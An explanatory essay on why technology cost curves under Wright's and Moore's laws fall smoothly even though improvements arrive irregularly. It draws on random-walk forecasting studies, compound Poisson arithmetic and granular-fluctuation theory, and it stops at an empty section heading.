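# Why technology costs fall smoothly when inventions arrive in jumps

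## What are Wright's law and Moore's law, and what needs explaining?

The cost of a technology is what people pay to make or buy one unit of what it delivers, such as a transistor, a watt of solar capacity or a kilogram of aluminium. Engineers and economists have plotted such costs since the 1920s, and many of the plots show costs falling by a roughly constant percentage each year, fast for some technologies and slowly for others. Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled this pattern in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using data on 53 technologies.

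Wright's law relates the fall in a technology's cost to the amount produced so far. Moore's law, in its general form, relates it to time. Neither formula has a term for inventions, although inventions presumably cause much of the fall in cost. Inventions come at irregular times and differ greatly in importance.

### Unit cost and the log scale

The usual measure is unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit. It is crude because it treats a transistor on a modern chip and a separate transistor from decades ago as the same good, though they perform very differently. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, use it anyway because it works for beer as well as for computers. They add that a crude measure should make costs harder to predict, which makes any regularity that still appears more surprising.

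Researchers nearly always plot the logarithm of unit cost (log cost, for short). Take an imaginary product that starts at $100 and gets 20% cheaper every year:

| Year | Unit cost | Fall in dollars | Log cost | Fall in log cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | – | 4.605 | – |
| 1 | $80.00 | $20.00 | 4.382 | 0.223 |
| 2 | $64.00 | $16.00 | 4.159 | 0.223 |
| 3 | $51.20 | $12.80 | 3.936 | 0.223 |
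| 4 | $40.96 | $10.24 | 3.713 | 0.223 |

A cost that falls by a constant percentage each year makes a straight line on a plot of its natural logarithm, because log cost drops by the same amount every year. If the same decline is plotted in dollars, the yearly drops shrink and progress seems to fade. The scale also affects how smooth a curve looks. A hundredfold fall in cost is a drop of 4.6 in log cost, while a year in which cost is 10% off the trend is a deviation of only about 0.1.

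### Wright's law

T. P. Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker. In 1936 he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", an article on how the cost of an aeroplane depends on the number built, which he had been studying since 1922. According to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright found that the average labour per aircraft falls by a fixed proportion each time the number of aircraft doubles, and that material and overhead costs fall too. Wright had little data. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, reports that one of his cases covered fewer than 150 aircraft and the other fewer than 40.

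As a formula for unit cost, the law is

c(y) = c(1) · y^(−α)

where y is cumulative production (everything made so far), c(1) is the cost of the first unit, and α sets how fast cost falls. Put 2y in place of y and divide by the original expression. The first-unit cost and the level of y both cancel, which leaves 2^(−α). This number is the progress ratio, the fraction of the old cost that remains after a doubling. With α = 0.32 it is 2^(−0.32) = 0.80, so each doubling cuts cost by about 20%. The dollar figures in the table then serve for Wright's law as well, with units 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in place of years 0 to 4. Ten doublings, or 1,024 units, bring cost down to about 11% of where it began.

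That value of α is close to what Wright found for labour, and it became something of a standard in the aircraft industry. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* examines the reliability of what it calls the "Minus One-third Curve or the Eighty Per Cent Curve". (An exponent of exactly one third gives a progress ratio of 79.4%.) Each 20% reduction takes more aircraft than the last, from one extra aircraft when going from one unit to two, to a thousand more when going from 1,000 to 2,000.

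Older studies plot two different quantities that are easy to confuse. Wright plotted the average labour per aircraft over all aircraft built so far, whereas J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War data, plotted the labour on each unit. For a power law, the choice mostly shifts the line on logarithmic axes without changing its slope. If the average after y units is c(1)·y^(−α), total labour is c(1)·y^(1−α), and the next unit takes roughly (1 − α) times the average once production is well under way. With α = 0.32, the unit curve lies about a third below the average curve.

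Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber at Plant No. 2 in Seattle is an example of Wright's law in a single factory. According to Mishina's reconstruction of the plant's record, the five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. The standard fit gives α = 0.472, which means that hours per aircraft fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, though Mishina warns that this simple estimate is statistically biased. As Boeing cut back production, hours per aircraft rose to 21,357 in December 1944.

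Wright's original claim was narrower than the law that now carries his name. He assumed that the manufacturer makes no major changes to the aircraft during construction. His reasons for the decline fit that assumption, since they are all gradual: workers get more proficient, interruptions grow rarer, machine setup time is spread over more units, and better tooling lets less skilled people do the work. Boeing, too, had more or less frozen the basic design of the B-17 before mass production started. However, Colasuonno, drawing on a 1956 report by Harold Asher, notes that labour hours may rise suddenly at the unit where a new model enters production.

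Later writers extended the law from one design in one factory to whole industries. Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, gives the example of solar panels, whose cost has fallen about 20% for every doubling of the number installed. The regularity is much more surprising for an industry, because the curve is still roughly straight even though it includes every invention that reached the factory floor, which a curve for a fixed design excludes by assumption.

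Even without inventions, one should not expect a perfectly straight line, as an argument in Asher's report shows. Suppose that total labour is the sum of several operations, each following its own version of Wright's law. The total can then follow the law exactly only if all the operations have the same α. In practice they differ. W. Z. Hirsch found in 1952 that the average progress ratio was 87.1% for machining and 75.4% for assembly. If the two start with equal shares of the labour, the first doubling saves about 19% of the total and the eleventh only about 15%, because machining improves more slowly and makes up a growing share of what is left. The bend is slight, and a noisy plot could easily hide it. So Wright's law is at best a good approximation, and an explanation of it need not produce a perfectly straight line.

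### Moore's law

Gordon Moore's observation concerned integrated circuits, which contain many electronic components made together on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, written while he directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, described a trade-off. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so the cost per component falls. Past some point, however, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

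Moore's argument was about cost from the start, although people remember his forecast as one about component counts. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, a drop of about 37% a year.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) that complexity had roughly doubled every year, but forecast that by the end of the decade it might double every two years instead. His reason was that one source of past gains, clever circuit and device design, was nearly exhausted. The Computer History Museum's *1965* gives a somewhat different account, in which he lowered the rate because newer data included a larger share of microprocessors, which are less dense than memory chips. The revision halved the slope on a log scale, so "Moore's law" has not always referred to the same rate.

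The general form drops the chips and keeps the steady rate:

c(t) = c(0) · e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, c(0) is the cost at the start, and m is the yearly fall in log cost. Cost falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−m) each year, so at m = 0.10 it falls 9.5% a year and halves about every seven years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) presents this formula as a generalisation of Moore's original statement, with the advantage that one can compare it across technologies.

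Taken literally, the two laws imply different causes of falling costs. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time, so nothing a firm or government does can make it fall faster. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, which stands in for effort and experience, so a factory's costs stop falling when it stops producing.

### Why the data can hardly tell them apart

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws become the same law if cumulative production grows exponentially. Write that growth as y(t) = y(0)·e^(gt), where g is the yearly log rate of growth, and substitute it into Wright's formula:

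c = c(1) · [y(0)·e^(gt)]^(−α) = c(1) · y(0)^(−α) · e^(−αgt)

Everything before the last factor is a constant, namely the cost at time zero. What remains is Moore's law with m = αg.

Suppose α = 0.32 and g = 0.30. Cumulative production then grows by 35% a year and doubles about every 2.3 years, and costs fall at a rate of m = αg = 0.096, or about 9% a year. These costs fit both Moore's law, with a steady yearly fall, and Wright's law, with a 20% fall per doubling of cumulative production. The two laws give different predictions only if the growth rate of production changes. If g fell to 0.10, the yearly decline would shrink to about 3% under Wright's law but stay at 9% under Moore's law.

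Nagy and colleagues tested the laws on 62 technologies, from chemicals and energy to computer hardware, using 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula only to the data before some past year, forecasting the costs of later years, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They tried six formulas: the two laws, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula by Goddard in which cost depends on annual output (pure economies of scale), and two hybrids. One hybrid, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison.

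Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew with the length of the forecast at nearly the same rate for all the formulas, and the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. Goddard's formula did worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters in addition to scale. The team also tested Sahal's point directly by computing the ratio m/g for each technology and comparing it with the separately measured α. The two values were generally very close.

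The test had two limitations. Wright's law gives the cost at a given level of production, so its forecasts used actual production figures from the later years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. And annual output rarely fell by much in the database, so the technologies were seldom in conditions where the two laws' predictions differ. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) similarly found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

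The choice between the two laws makes little difference to the question of smoothness, because both give a roughly straight line, and its straightness needs explaining. Whether production causes the decline in cost is a separate question, which cannot be settled with data in which everything grows exponentially.

### Inventions beside the line

An invention is the first conception or demonstration of a new device or method. It has no effect on unit cost until someone uses it in production. Commercial innovation is bringing the invention to market. Robinson (1979), in *Technological Shift*, uses "innovation process" for the whole cycle from invention to full commercialisation. An improvement is one identifiable change in a product or process that lowers unit cost, and its size is the fall in log cost it causes. A single invention may lead to hundreds of improvements, or to none. Sahal (1984),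 in *Metaprogress functions*, made a related distinction between learning to use existing techniques and learning to develop new ones.

The integrated circuit went through all of this. Robert Noyce conceived it at Fairchild in 1959, according to Intel's *Moore's Law graph*, and early buyers were mainly military. Moore dates the first integrated circuits to 1961, with lines about 25 micrometres wide. By 1975, the lines on the most complex device were 5 micrometres wide. Noyce's idea was an invention, and each reduction in line width that made components cheaper was an improvement.

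Moore starts his count from the first planar transistor, a flat design that dates from 1959, the same year as Noyce's idea. The first integrated circuits followed in 1961. The next device Moore dates is a 1975 memory chip, which used a new principle, moving packets of charge across the silicon without needing contacts to the individual components. A fuller list would fill some of that fourteen-year gap, though probably not at even intervals. From 1959 to 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips doubled about once a year, a total increase of about 65,000-fold, and the cost of each electronic function fell several thousand-fold. If "several thousand" means three thousand, cost fell by an average of 39% a year, close to the 37% implied by the 1965 forecast. If cost had fallen only when the dated devices appeared, it would have dropped sharply between 1959 and 1961 and then stayed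 flat until 1975.

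## How smooth are the cost curves?

A cost that falls by an average of 39% a year could fall 39% every year, or 10% one year and 59% the next. Explaining why cost curves are smooth therefore requires first measuring how smooth they are. From year to year, they are rougher than the usual charts suggest.

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 series of yearly costs, each covering 8 to 79 years. They dropped 13, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, because a statistical test did not show that their costs had fallen. Their results are based on the remaining 53.

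### Noise that stays

They describe each technology with a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is log cost, μ is the drift (negative if cost is falling), and n(t) is the noise, a new random number each year with mean zero. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the noise.

The older method was to fit a straight line to log cost and treat each departure from it as temporary. In a random walk, log cost changes each year by an average step plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. If a silicon shortage adds 0.15 to the log cost of solar modules one year, every later cost is about 16% higher than it would have been, unless another shock offsets it. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because it forecasts better, especially over short horizons. Most of the series are too short for a formal test to distinguish between the two models.

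Five of the series show the range. The fifth column gives the volatility one would expect from the drift alone, calculated with a formula explained below.

| Technology | Years of data | Drift μ | Volatility K | K expected from drift | K as a multiple of yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
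| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 4 |

The transistor is the famous case, but its cost falls unusually smoothly. With these figures and normally distributed noise, the cost of a transistor would rise in about one year in fifty, compared with one in eight for DRAM and one in four for solar modules. Volatility is larger than yearly progress in 24 of the 53 technologies and equal to it, after rounding, in seven more. So for a typical technology in the sample, the noise in a given year is about as large as the progress.

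Faster technologies are also noisier. Across the sample, a straight-line fit gives

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

with an R² of 0.87, meaning that the line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. A fit on logarithmic axes gives K ≈ 0.51·(−μ)^0.72, with an R² of 0.73. Since the exponent is below one, noise grows less than in proportion to progress. When log cost falls by 0.01 a year, the second formula puts the noise at nearly twice the progress, and when it falls by 0.50, at about 60% of it. (The same ratio bears on how many separate improvements a year's progress can contain.)

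The R² of 0.87 probably makes the relation look tighter than it is. A straight-line fit depends heavily on five series, four for computer and electronic hardware and one for DNA sequencing, which have drifts of −0.36 or faster. None of the other 48 is faster than −0.12. The selection of technologies also makes the relation look tighter. To pass the test for improvement, a series with 16 yearly changes needs a volatility below roughly three times its yearly progress, so the test excludes slow, noisy technologies. Brazilian ethanol, with a drift of −0.05 and a volatility of 0.22, was one of the 13 excluded. However, the test would not have excluded a fast technology with very little noise, and the sample has none. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected the relation, but they suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement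 amplifies fluctuations.

### Why the noise disappears over decades

Cost curves can look straight even when yearly noise is as large as yearly progress, because drift accumulates faster than noise. After t years, drift has moved log cost by μt. The noise terms partly cancel. Their variances add up to K²t, so the typical size of their sum is K√t. The ratio of accumulated noise to accumulated drift is therefore K/(|μ|√t), which shrinks over time.

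With the values for solar modules (μ = −0.10, K = 0.15), this gives:

| Years | Accumulated drift | Typical accumulated noise | Noise divided by drift | Cost as a share of starting cost, middle two thirds of cases | Chance that cost has not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 78–105% | 25% |
| 10 | −1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 23–59% | 2% |
| 30 | −3.00 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 2.2–11% | 0.01% |

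Over one year, the noise in costs is much larger than the trend, but over thirty years the trend is larger. The trend exceeds the noise after a little over two years for solar modules and about sixteen years for primary aluminium.

A cost curve can look straight and still be hard to predict. The uncertainty in the table shrinks relative to the total fall but keeps growing in absolute terms, and after thirty years the top of the likely range is five times the bottom. The slope is uncertain too, because with 33 yearly changes the standard error of the estimated drift is 0.15/√33, or about 0.026, which is a quarter of the drift.

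The square-root argument works for any series in which the drift stays constant and the shocks do not keep reinforcing one another, whatever the technology. It does not explain why the drift, μ, should stay roughly the same for thirty years while engineers exhaust old ideas and find new ones.

### Testing the drift by forecasting

Farmer and Lafond tested whether the drift is in fact constant by hindcasting. For each technology and each possible starting year, they took six consecutive years of data (five yearly changes), estimated μ and K, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. The procedure produced 6,391 forecasts. If the model is right and the shocks are independent, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

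K²(τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used for the estimate. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast date. The second comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year one extrapolates. With m = 5, the two terms are equal at five years, and beyond that the error in the drift matters more. For a technology as volatile as solar modules, the typical error at twenty years is 1.5 in log cost, a factor of about 4.5. If one uses 33 yearly changes instead of five, it falls to a factor of about 2.3. (Uncertainty about K itself makes the errors somewhat larger.)

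The actual errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. A model in which a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change matched the errors well at nearly all horizons when θ = 0.63. With that value, long-run noise is about 38% larger, and the ratio after thirty years in the example is 0.38 instead of 0.27.

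Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. If the shocks were independent and the drift were known perfectly, the same values of μ and K would give about 0.3%.

The best evidence for a steady drift comes from varying how many years of past data each forecast uses. If technologies often switched from one rate of progress to another, longer windows would eventually make forecasts worse. Instead, errors fell as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by roughly the amount a constant drift implies. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test longer windows. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast, a possible sign of slowing, though few series reach that far. Some series contain clear breaks in trend, and a few technologies have had very large jumps, but across the whole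 sample such events were not common or large enough to ruin the forecasts.

### Production instead of time

Lafond and colleagues applied the same method to Wright's law in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They replaced the constant drift with the growth of cumulative production, so that the yearly change in log cost is a fixed multiple of the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus noise. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

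Growth in cumulative production explains very little of why costs fall faster in some years than in others. Accounting for it leaves a volatility of 0.226 for transistors, compared with 0.240 when only time is used. For DRAM the volatility is 0.380 instead of 0.383, and for solar modules it is 0.145 instead of 0.153.

Part of the reason is that cumulative production fluctuates much less than annual production. If annual production grows at a log rate g with volatility σ, the volatility of cumulative production is approximately σ·√tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At g = 0.10, that is only 22% of σ. For DRAM, which grew much faster, the formula predicts 0.139 from a production volatility of 0.253, and the measured value is 0.133. Plotting costs against cumulative production, as Wright's law does, is therefore similar to plotting them against time.

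This is also a reason to distrust a tight fit on such a plot. Two series that both trend steadily will line up well even if neither affects the other, a problem statisticians call spurious regression. Lafond and colleagues found warning signs of it in about half of their technologies when they fitted the levels of cost and production in the usual way, which is one reason they worked with yearly changes instead.

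### What flatters the picture

Yearly deviations look small on a log scale when the total fall is large, and smaller still when several technologies share a chart. Transistor cost fell by about 18 log units, a factor of roughly a hundred million. On a chart 20 centimetres tall that just fits this fall, a typical yearly shock of 0.24 log units moves the curve by less than 3 millimetres. Typical shocks to solar module cost would measure about 9 millimetres on solar's own chart but less than 2 on the transistor chart, where solar also looks smooth.

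Many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging removes some of the roughness. It also creates autocorrelation, as Holbrook Working showed in 1960. A price rise at the start of November lifts this year's average by only a sixth of its size and next year's by all of it, so a single shock shows up as two successive rises. For a cost that moves continuously, averaging makes the measured volatility about 18% too low and gives successive yearly changes a correlation of one quarter. In Farmer and Lafond's model, that correlation corresponds to θ of about 0.27, which is also the average of their separate estimates for each technology, excluding eight doubtful ones. Averaging could therefore account for all of the autocorrelation in a typical series, but not for the θ of 0.63 needed to match the forecast errors. Slow changes in the drift are one possible explanation for the rest.

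Some of the series record prices instead of costs, which could make the curves look either rougher or smoother. The solar series is an average selling price, so it includes profit margins. Margins that rise and fall with demand add noise unrelated to technology, and the price of solar modules strayed far from its trend in the early 2000s. But if a firm sets prices according to where it expects costs to go, its prices will follow a smoother curve than its costs.

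Changes in product quality affect the slope of a cost curve as well as its smoothness. Units that ignore quality should generally make costs harder to predict, but they can also hide a jump. If a new television is twice as good as the old one and costs the same, the cost per television does not change.

Selection is the most serious of these problems. The main criterion for including a technology was the availability of published data. Researchers had gathered much of this data to draw experience curves, which Lafond and colleagues say probably gives the database a strong sample bias. Of the 53 improving technologies, 39 are chemicals and metals that the database files under chemistry, and many of these come from a single 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on 10,000 random halves of the sample, and the growth of the errors kept its shape. This shows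 that no small group of technologies drives the result, but the test can't correct for technologies missing from the database, such as products that failed early and so are unlikely to have twenty years of cost data.

Some well-documented goods show no downward trend in price. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, without any clear direction. The pattern is therefore limited to technologies that have improved for long enough to leave a record, whose rate of improvement tends to be fairly steady.

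### Newer data

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules can be checked against later data. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt, and a drift of −0.10 puts the central forecast for 2023 at $0.30 in 2013 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost for 2023 of $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was good, but the test is weak because the 95% interval ran from about $0.07 to $1.26.

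Baumgärtner and Farmer write that outcomes have typically fallen within the 95% intervals of forecasts made with this method. They base this on two earlier studies and do not retest the global trends, because any test on two short series would be meaningless. Farmer is an author of both earlier studies, so this is not independent confirmation.

Their new evidence shows that the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, and so has the cost of everything else needed to build a solar farm, such as installation and permits. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have fluctuated for almost three decades without falling. Baumgärtner and Farmer say this is plausibly because turbines got cheaper partly by getting bigger, which made them harder to install. If both trends continue, the cost of wind power will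 fall more and more slowly towards a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour.

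## When do separate jumps add up to a steady trend?

A random walk describes the noise in a cost series but doesn't explain its source. One possible source is the improvements themselves, which arrive at irregular times and differ in size, so progress would vary from year to year even if nothing else affected the cost.

### Random arrivals

Suppose that improvements to a technology arrive at random and independently of one another, on average λ of them a year. Each lowers log cost by some amount, with average s. Let v be the coefficient of variation of these amounts, which is their standard deviation divided by their average (zero if all improvements are the same size). Percentage cuts multiply, so their logarithms add, and the fall in log cost over a year is the sum of the sizes of that year's improvements. Statisticians call this a compound Poisson process.

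The average yearly fall is λs. To find the spread around it, divide the year into n intervals so short that each contains one improvement with probability λ/n and otherwise none. The average squared size of an improvement is s²(1 + v²), so the average squared fall in one interval is (λ/n)·s²(1 + v²). The variance is this number minus the square of the interval's average fall, which becomes negligible as the intervals shrink. Since the intervals are independent, their variances add up to λs²(1 + v²) for the year. Taking the square root and dividing by the average fall gives

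relative fluctuation = √((1 + v²)/λ)

The 1 comes from irregular timing and the v² from unequal sizes. If firms delivered exactly λ improvements every year, only v²/λ would remain under the root. Over T years, firms deliver λT improvements on average, so the relative fluctuation falls to √((1 + v²)/(λT)).

The log costs of two imaginary technologies each fall by 0.10 a year on average. One gets 4 improvements a year of 2.5% each, and the other gets 100 of 0.1% each.

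| | 4 a year, 2.5% each | 100 a year, 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fall in log cost | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly fall | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Relative fluctuation over 1 year | 50% | 10% |
| Relative fluctuation over 10 years | 16% | 3% |
| Relative fluctuation over 30 years | 9% | 2% |
| Chance of a year with less than half the average progress | 9% | less than one in a million |

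Even four improvements a year are enough to make a thirty-year curve look fairly straight. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent changes in log cost settles near its expected value. It settles more slowly when the improvements differ in size. With v = 3, the technology with 4 improvements a year would have a relative fluctuation of 158%, and it would need 40 a year to get back to 50%.

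### When one shock hits every improvement

A recession or a cut in research budgets can delay many improvements at once. To include this in the model, let the arrival rate itself vary from year to year, with a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of its average. The square of the relative fluctuation is then

(1 + v²)/λ + c²

More improvements shrink the term with λ but don't change c². If c is 0.2 and all improvements are the same size, the relative fluctuation is 54% with 4 improvements a year, 22% with 100, and 20% with a million. Beyond about 25 a year, where the two terms are equal, additional improvements make the curve only slightly smoother. *Fluctuation scaling in complex systems* (Eisler, Bartos and Kertész, 2007) reviews how fluctuations grow with averages in fields from ecology to the stock market. It derives the equal-size version of the formula above for tokens that wander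 over a network while their total number varies.

Shared shocks average out over time if each year's shock is independent of the last, because c² is then also divided by T, but a shock that lasts for decades doesn't average out.

Improvements can also depend on one another without any outside shock, for example when one change to a production process makes the next one easier. Eisler and colleagues show that if these links fade slowly, leaving even distant improvements slightly correlated, the standard deviation of the sum of N improvements grows as N^H, where H lies between ½ (independent improvements) and 1 (perfectly correlated improvements). At H = 0.75, ten thousand improvements average out only as well as a hundred independent ones.

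### When a few contributors dominate

Averaging also works badly when the contributors are very unequal. The effective number of contributors, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of the total, measures how badly. Ten equal contributors have an effective number of ten. If one component makes up half of a product's cost and fifty others make up 1% each, the squared shares add up to 0.255, so the effective number is 3.9. If the cost of each component fluctuates independently by the same percentage, these 51 components average out about as well as four equal ones.

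The best-known application is to whole economies. Economists often argued that the troubles and successes of individual firms cancel out in national output, so fluctuations in GDP must come from shocks that hit all firms. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) starts with the arithmetic behind this view. If a million firms of equal size each have independent yearly shocks of 12%, output fluctuates by 12%/√1,000,000, or 0.012%, far below the roughly 1% economists observe.

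But firms differ in size. The fluctuation in output is then the typical firm's fluctuation times h, the square root of the sum of the firms' squared shares. (Gabaix defines a firm's share as its sales divided by GDP, so the shares need not add up to one.) For the United States in 2008, h was 5.3%, which gives a fluctuation of 0.63%, about fifty times as large as in the economy of equal firms. Since 1/h² is about 356, shocks to millions of firms average out only about as well as shocks to 356 equal firms would. Gabaix also found that the actual shocks to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in GDP growth.

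His result depends on large firms being as volatile, in percentage terms, as small ones. He argues that when Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, the new ones are subject to the same shocks as the old, so growth does not make the company steadier. It is less safe to assume that a technology's large components are as volatile as its small ones. The component that makes up half the cost may contain many parts that improve independently, in which case an effective number of 3.9 is too low. The shares also change over time, because components that improve slowly come to make up most of the total cost. In the model studied in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, 2009), the number of such bottlenecks determines whether progress is steady or comes in occasional large changes.

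### When a few improvements are enormous

The same measure applies to improvements. For n improvements whose sizes have coefficient of variation v, the effective number is about n/(1 + v²), so the relative fluctuation is one divided by the square root of that number. This only works if v is finite, which it is not for some size distributions.

The standard example is a power law, in which the proportion of items larger than x falls as x^(−ζ). The exponent ζ is the tail index, and a low value means a heavy tail. With ζ = 4, items above 1,000 are one ten-thousandth as common as items above 100. With ζ = 0.7, they are a fifth as common. The variance is finite only if ζ is above 2, and the average is finite only if ζ is above 1. Gabaix worked out how the fluctuation of a total shrinks as the number of contributors, N, grows:

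| Tail index | Fluctuation shrinks like | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 1/√N | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1/N^(1/3) | 22% | 4.6% | 1% |
| 1 | 1/ln N | 22% | 11% | 7% |

Each row omits a factor that does not depend on N, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The size distribution of American firms is close to the last row. When the index is below 1, the largest item never becomes a negligible share of the total. At 0.7, its share is at least 30% on average, however many items there are.

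Some measures of innovation have tails this heavy. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated tail indices for measures of a patent's importance. They found values between 3 and 5 for citations by other patents. For financial measures, including valuations of Dutch and British patents and Harvard University's licence income, they found about 0.7 and concluded that the variance and possibly even the average may not exist. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) summarises Sornette and Zajdenweber's related argument that a few major, unpredictable innovations may account for a substantial fraction of all the wealth that research creates. It also says that determining whether the extreme tail is a power law is a delicate statistical problem.

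The main alternative is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Silverberg and Verspagen say that their distributions resemble a lognormal except in the tail. A lognormal has a finite variance, so the jumps eventually average out, but this can take very many innovations. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) found that the top 10% of innovations captured between 48% and 93% of the returns, depending on the dataset. If the sizes are lognormal, a share of 48% implies that 1 + v² is about 4.6, and a share of 93% implies about 2,000. In the most skewed case, about 2,000 innovations average out only as well as a single one would if all were the same size. The paper likewise concludes that even a large portfolio of projects keeps a lot of its variability.

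Falls in log cost are probably not distributed like financial returns. If they were, cost curves would look like staircases. One patent can earn a thousand times as much as another because its market is a thousand times as large, even if both cut costs by the same percentage. The log scale also limits how much improvements can differ in size. An improvement a thousand times as large as a 2.5% cut would lower log cost by 25, dividing the cost by about 70 billion. The log cost of transistors fell by only 18 over the entire 38 years of data.

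Farmer and Lafond looked for heavy tails in the costs themselves and found little evidence of them in their forecast errors. They simulated random walks with two kinds of heavy-tailed noise (Student distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom). This noise raised forecast errors mostly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were too large at long horizons as well. However, both kinds of noise have a finite variance, so the simulations did not cover tails as heavy as those of financial returns. A few decades of data per technology would also usually miss a jump that happens once a century.

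### Working backwards from the data

The formula can also be turned around to estimate how many improvements a technology gets. Farmer and Lafond did not do this, and the numbers below are only simple arithmetic on their drift μ and volatility K. If all the volatility comes from the random arrival of improvements, then K/|μ| equals √((1 + v²)/λ), and therefore

λ/(1 + v²) = (μ/K)²

For transistors this is (0.50/0.24)², or 4.3 equal-sized improvements a year. For DRAM it is (0.45/0.38)², or 1.4. If the sizes vary, the same volatility is compatible with more and smaller improvements:

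| Assumed variation in size | Transistors: number per year | Transistors: average cut | DRAM: number per year | DRAM: average cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 4.3 | 11% | 1.4 | 27% |
| v = 1 | 8.7 | 6% | 2.8 | 15% |
| v = 3 | 43 | 1% | 14 | 3% |

Sampling error alone is roughly 30% for transistors and 40% for DRAM, but the assumption that all the volatility comes from improvements matters more.

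Input prices, profit margins and measurement errors all add to volatility, which makes the inferred number of improvements too low. If they cause half the variance of the yearly changes, the true number is twice the one in the table. Such factors must affect DRAM, because its volatility implies that its cost rises in about one year in eight, and improvements alone can't raise a cost. For solar modules, the formula gives fewer than one equal-sized improvement every two years, which is hard to believe for a whole industry. Shared shocks also make the inferred number too low. If the arrival rate of improvements for transistors varied by 48% from year to year, that would explain all the volatility, and the true number could be arbitrarily large.

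Slow adoption biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If factories adopt each improvement gradually, so that its effect on average cost is spread evenly over five years, each yearly change is an average of five years of improvements. The variance is then a fifth as large, which makes the inferred number five times too high. Averaging costs over each year also inflates the estimate, but by less. Correcting for it would lower the estimate from 4.3 to 2.9 for transistors and from 1.4 to 0.9 for DRAM.

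When inventions are adopted slowly, a year of large cost reductions should tend to follow another. If each invention's effect is spread evenly over five years, cost changes in neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.8. Farmer and Lafond estimated the carry-over parameter θ at 0.19 for transistors and 0.14 for DRAM, which corresponds to correlations of 0.18 and 0.14. Both are below the 0.25 that yearly averaging would produce on its own. This is some evidence against long adoption lags in these two series, though independent noise from other sources could lower the correlation, and the estimates are imprecise because they rest on fewer than forty yearly changes.

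So we cannot infer the number of improvements from the volatility figures. But if improvements are numerous, as one would expect in semiconductors, and do not differ enormously in size, most of the volatility must come from something other than their random arrival.

### More improvements or larger ones?

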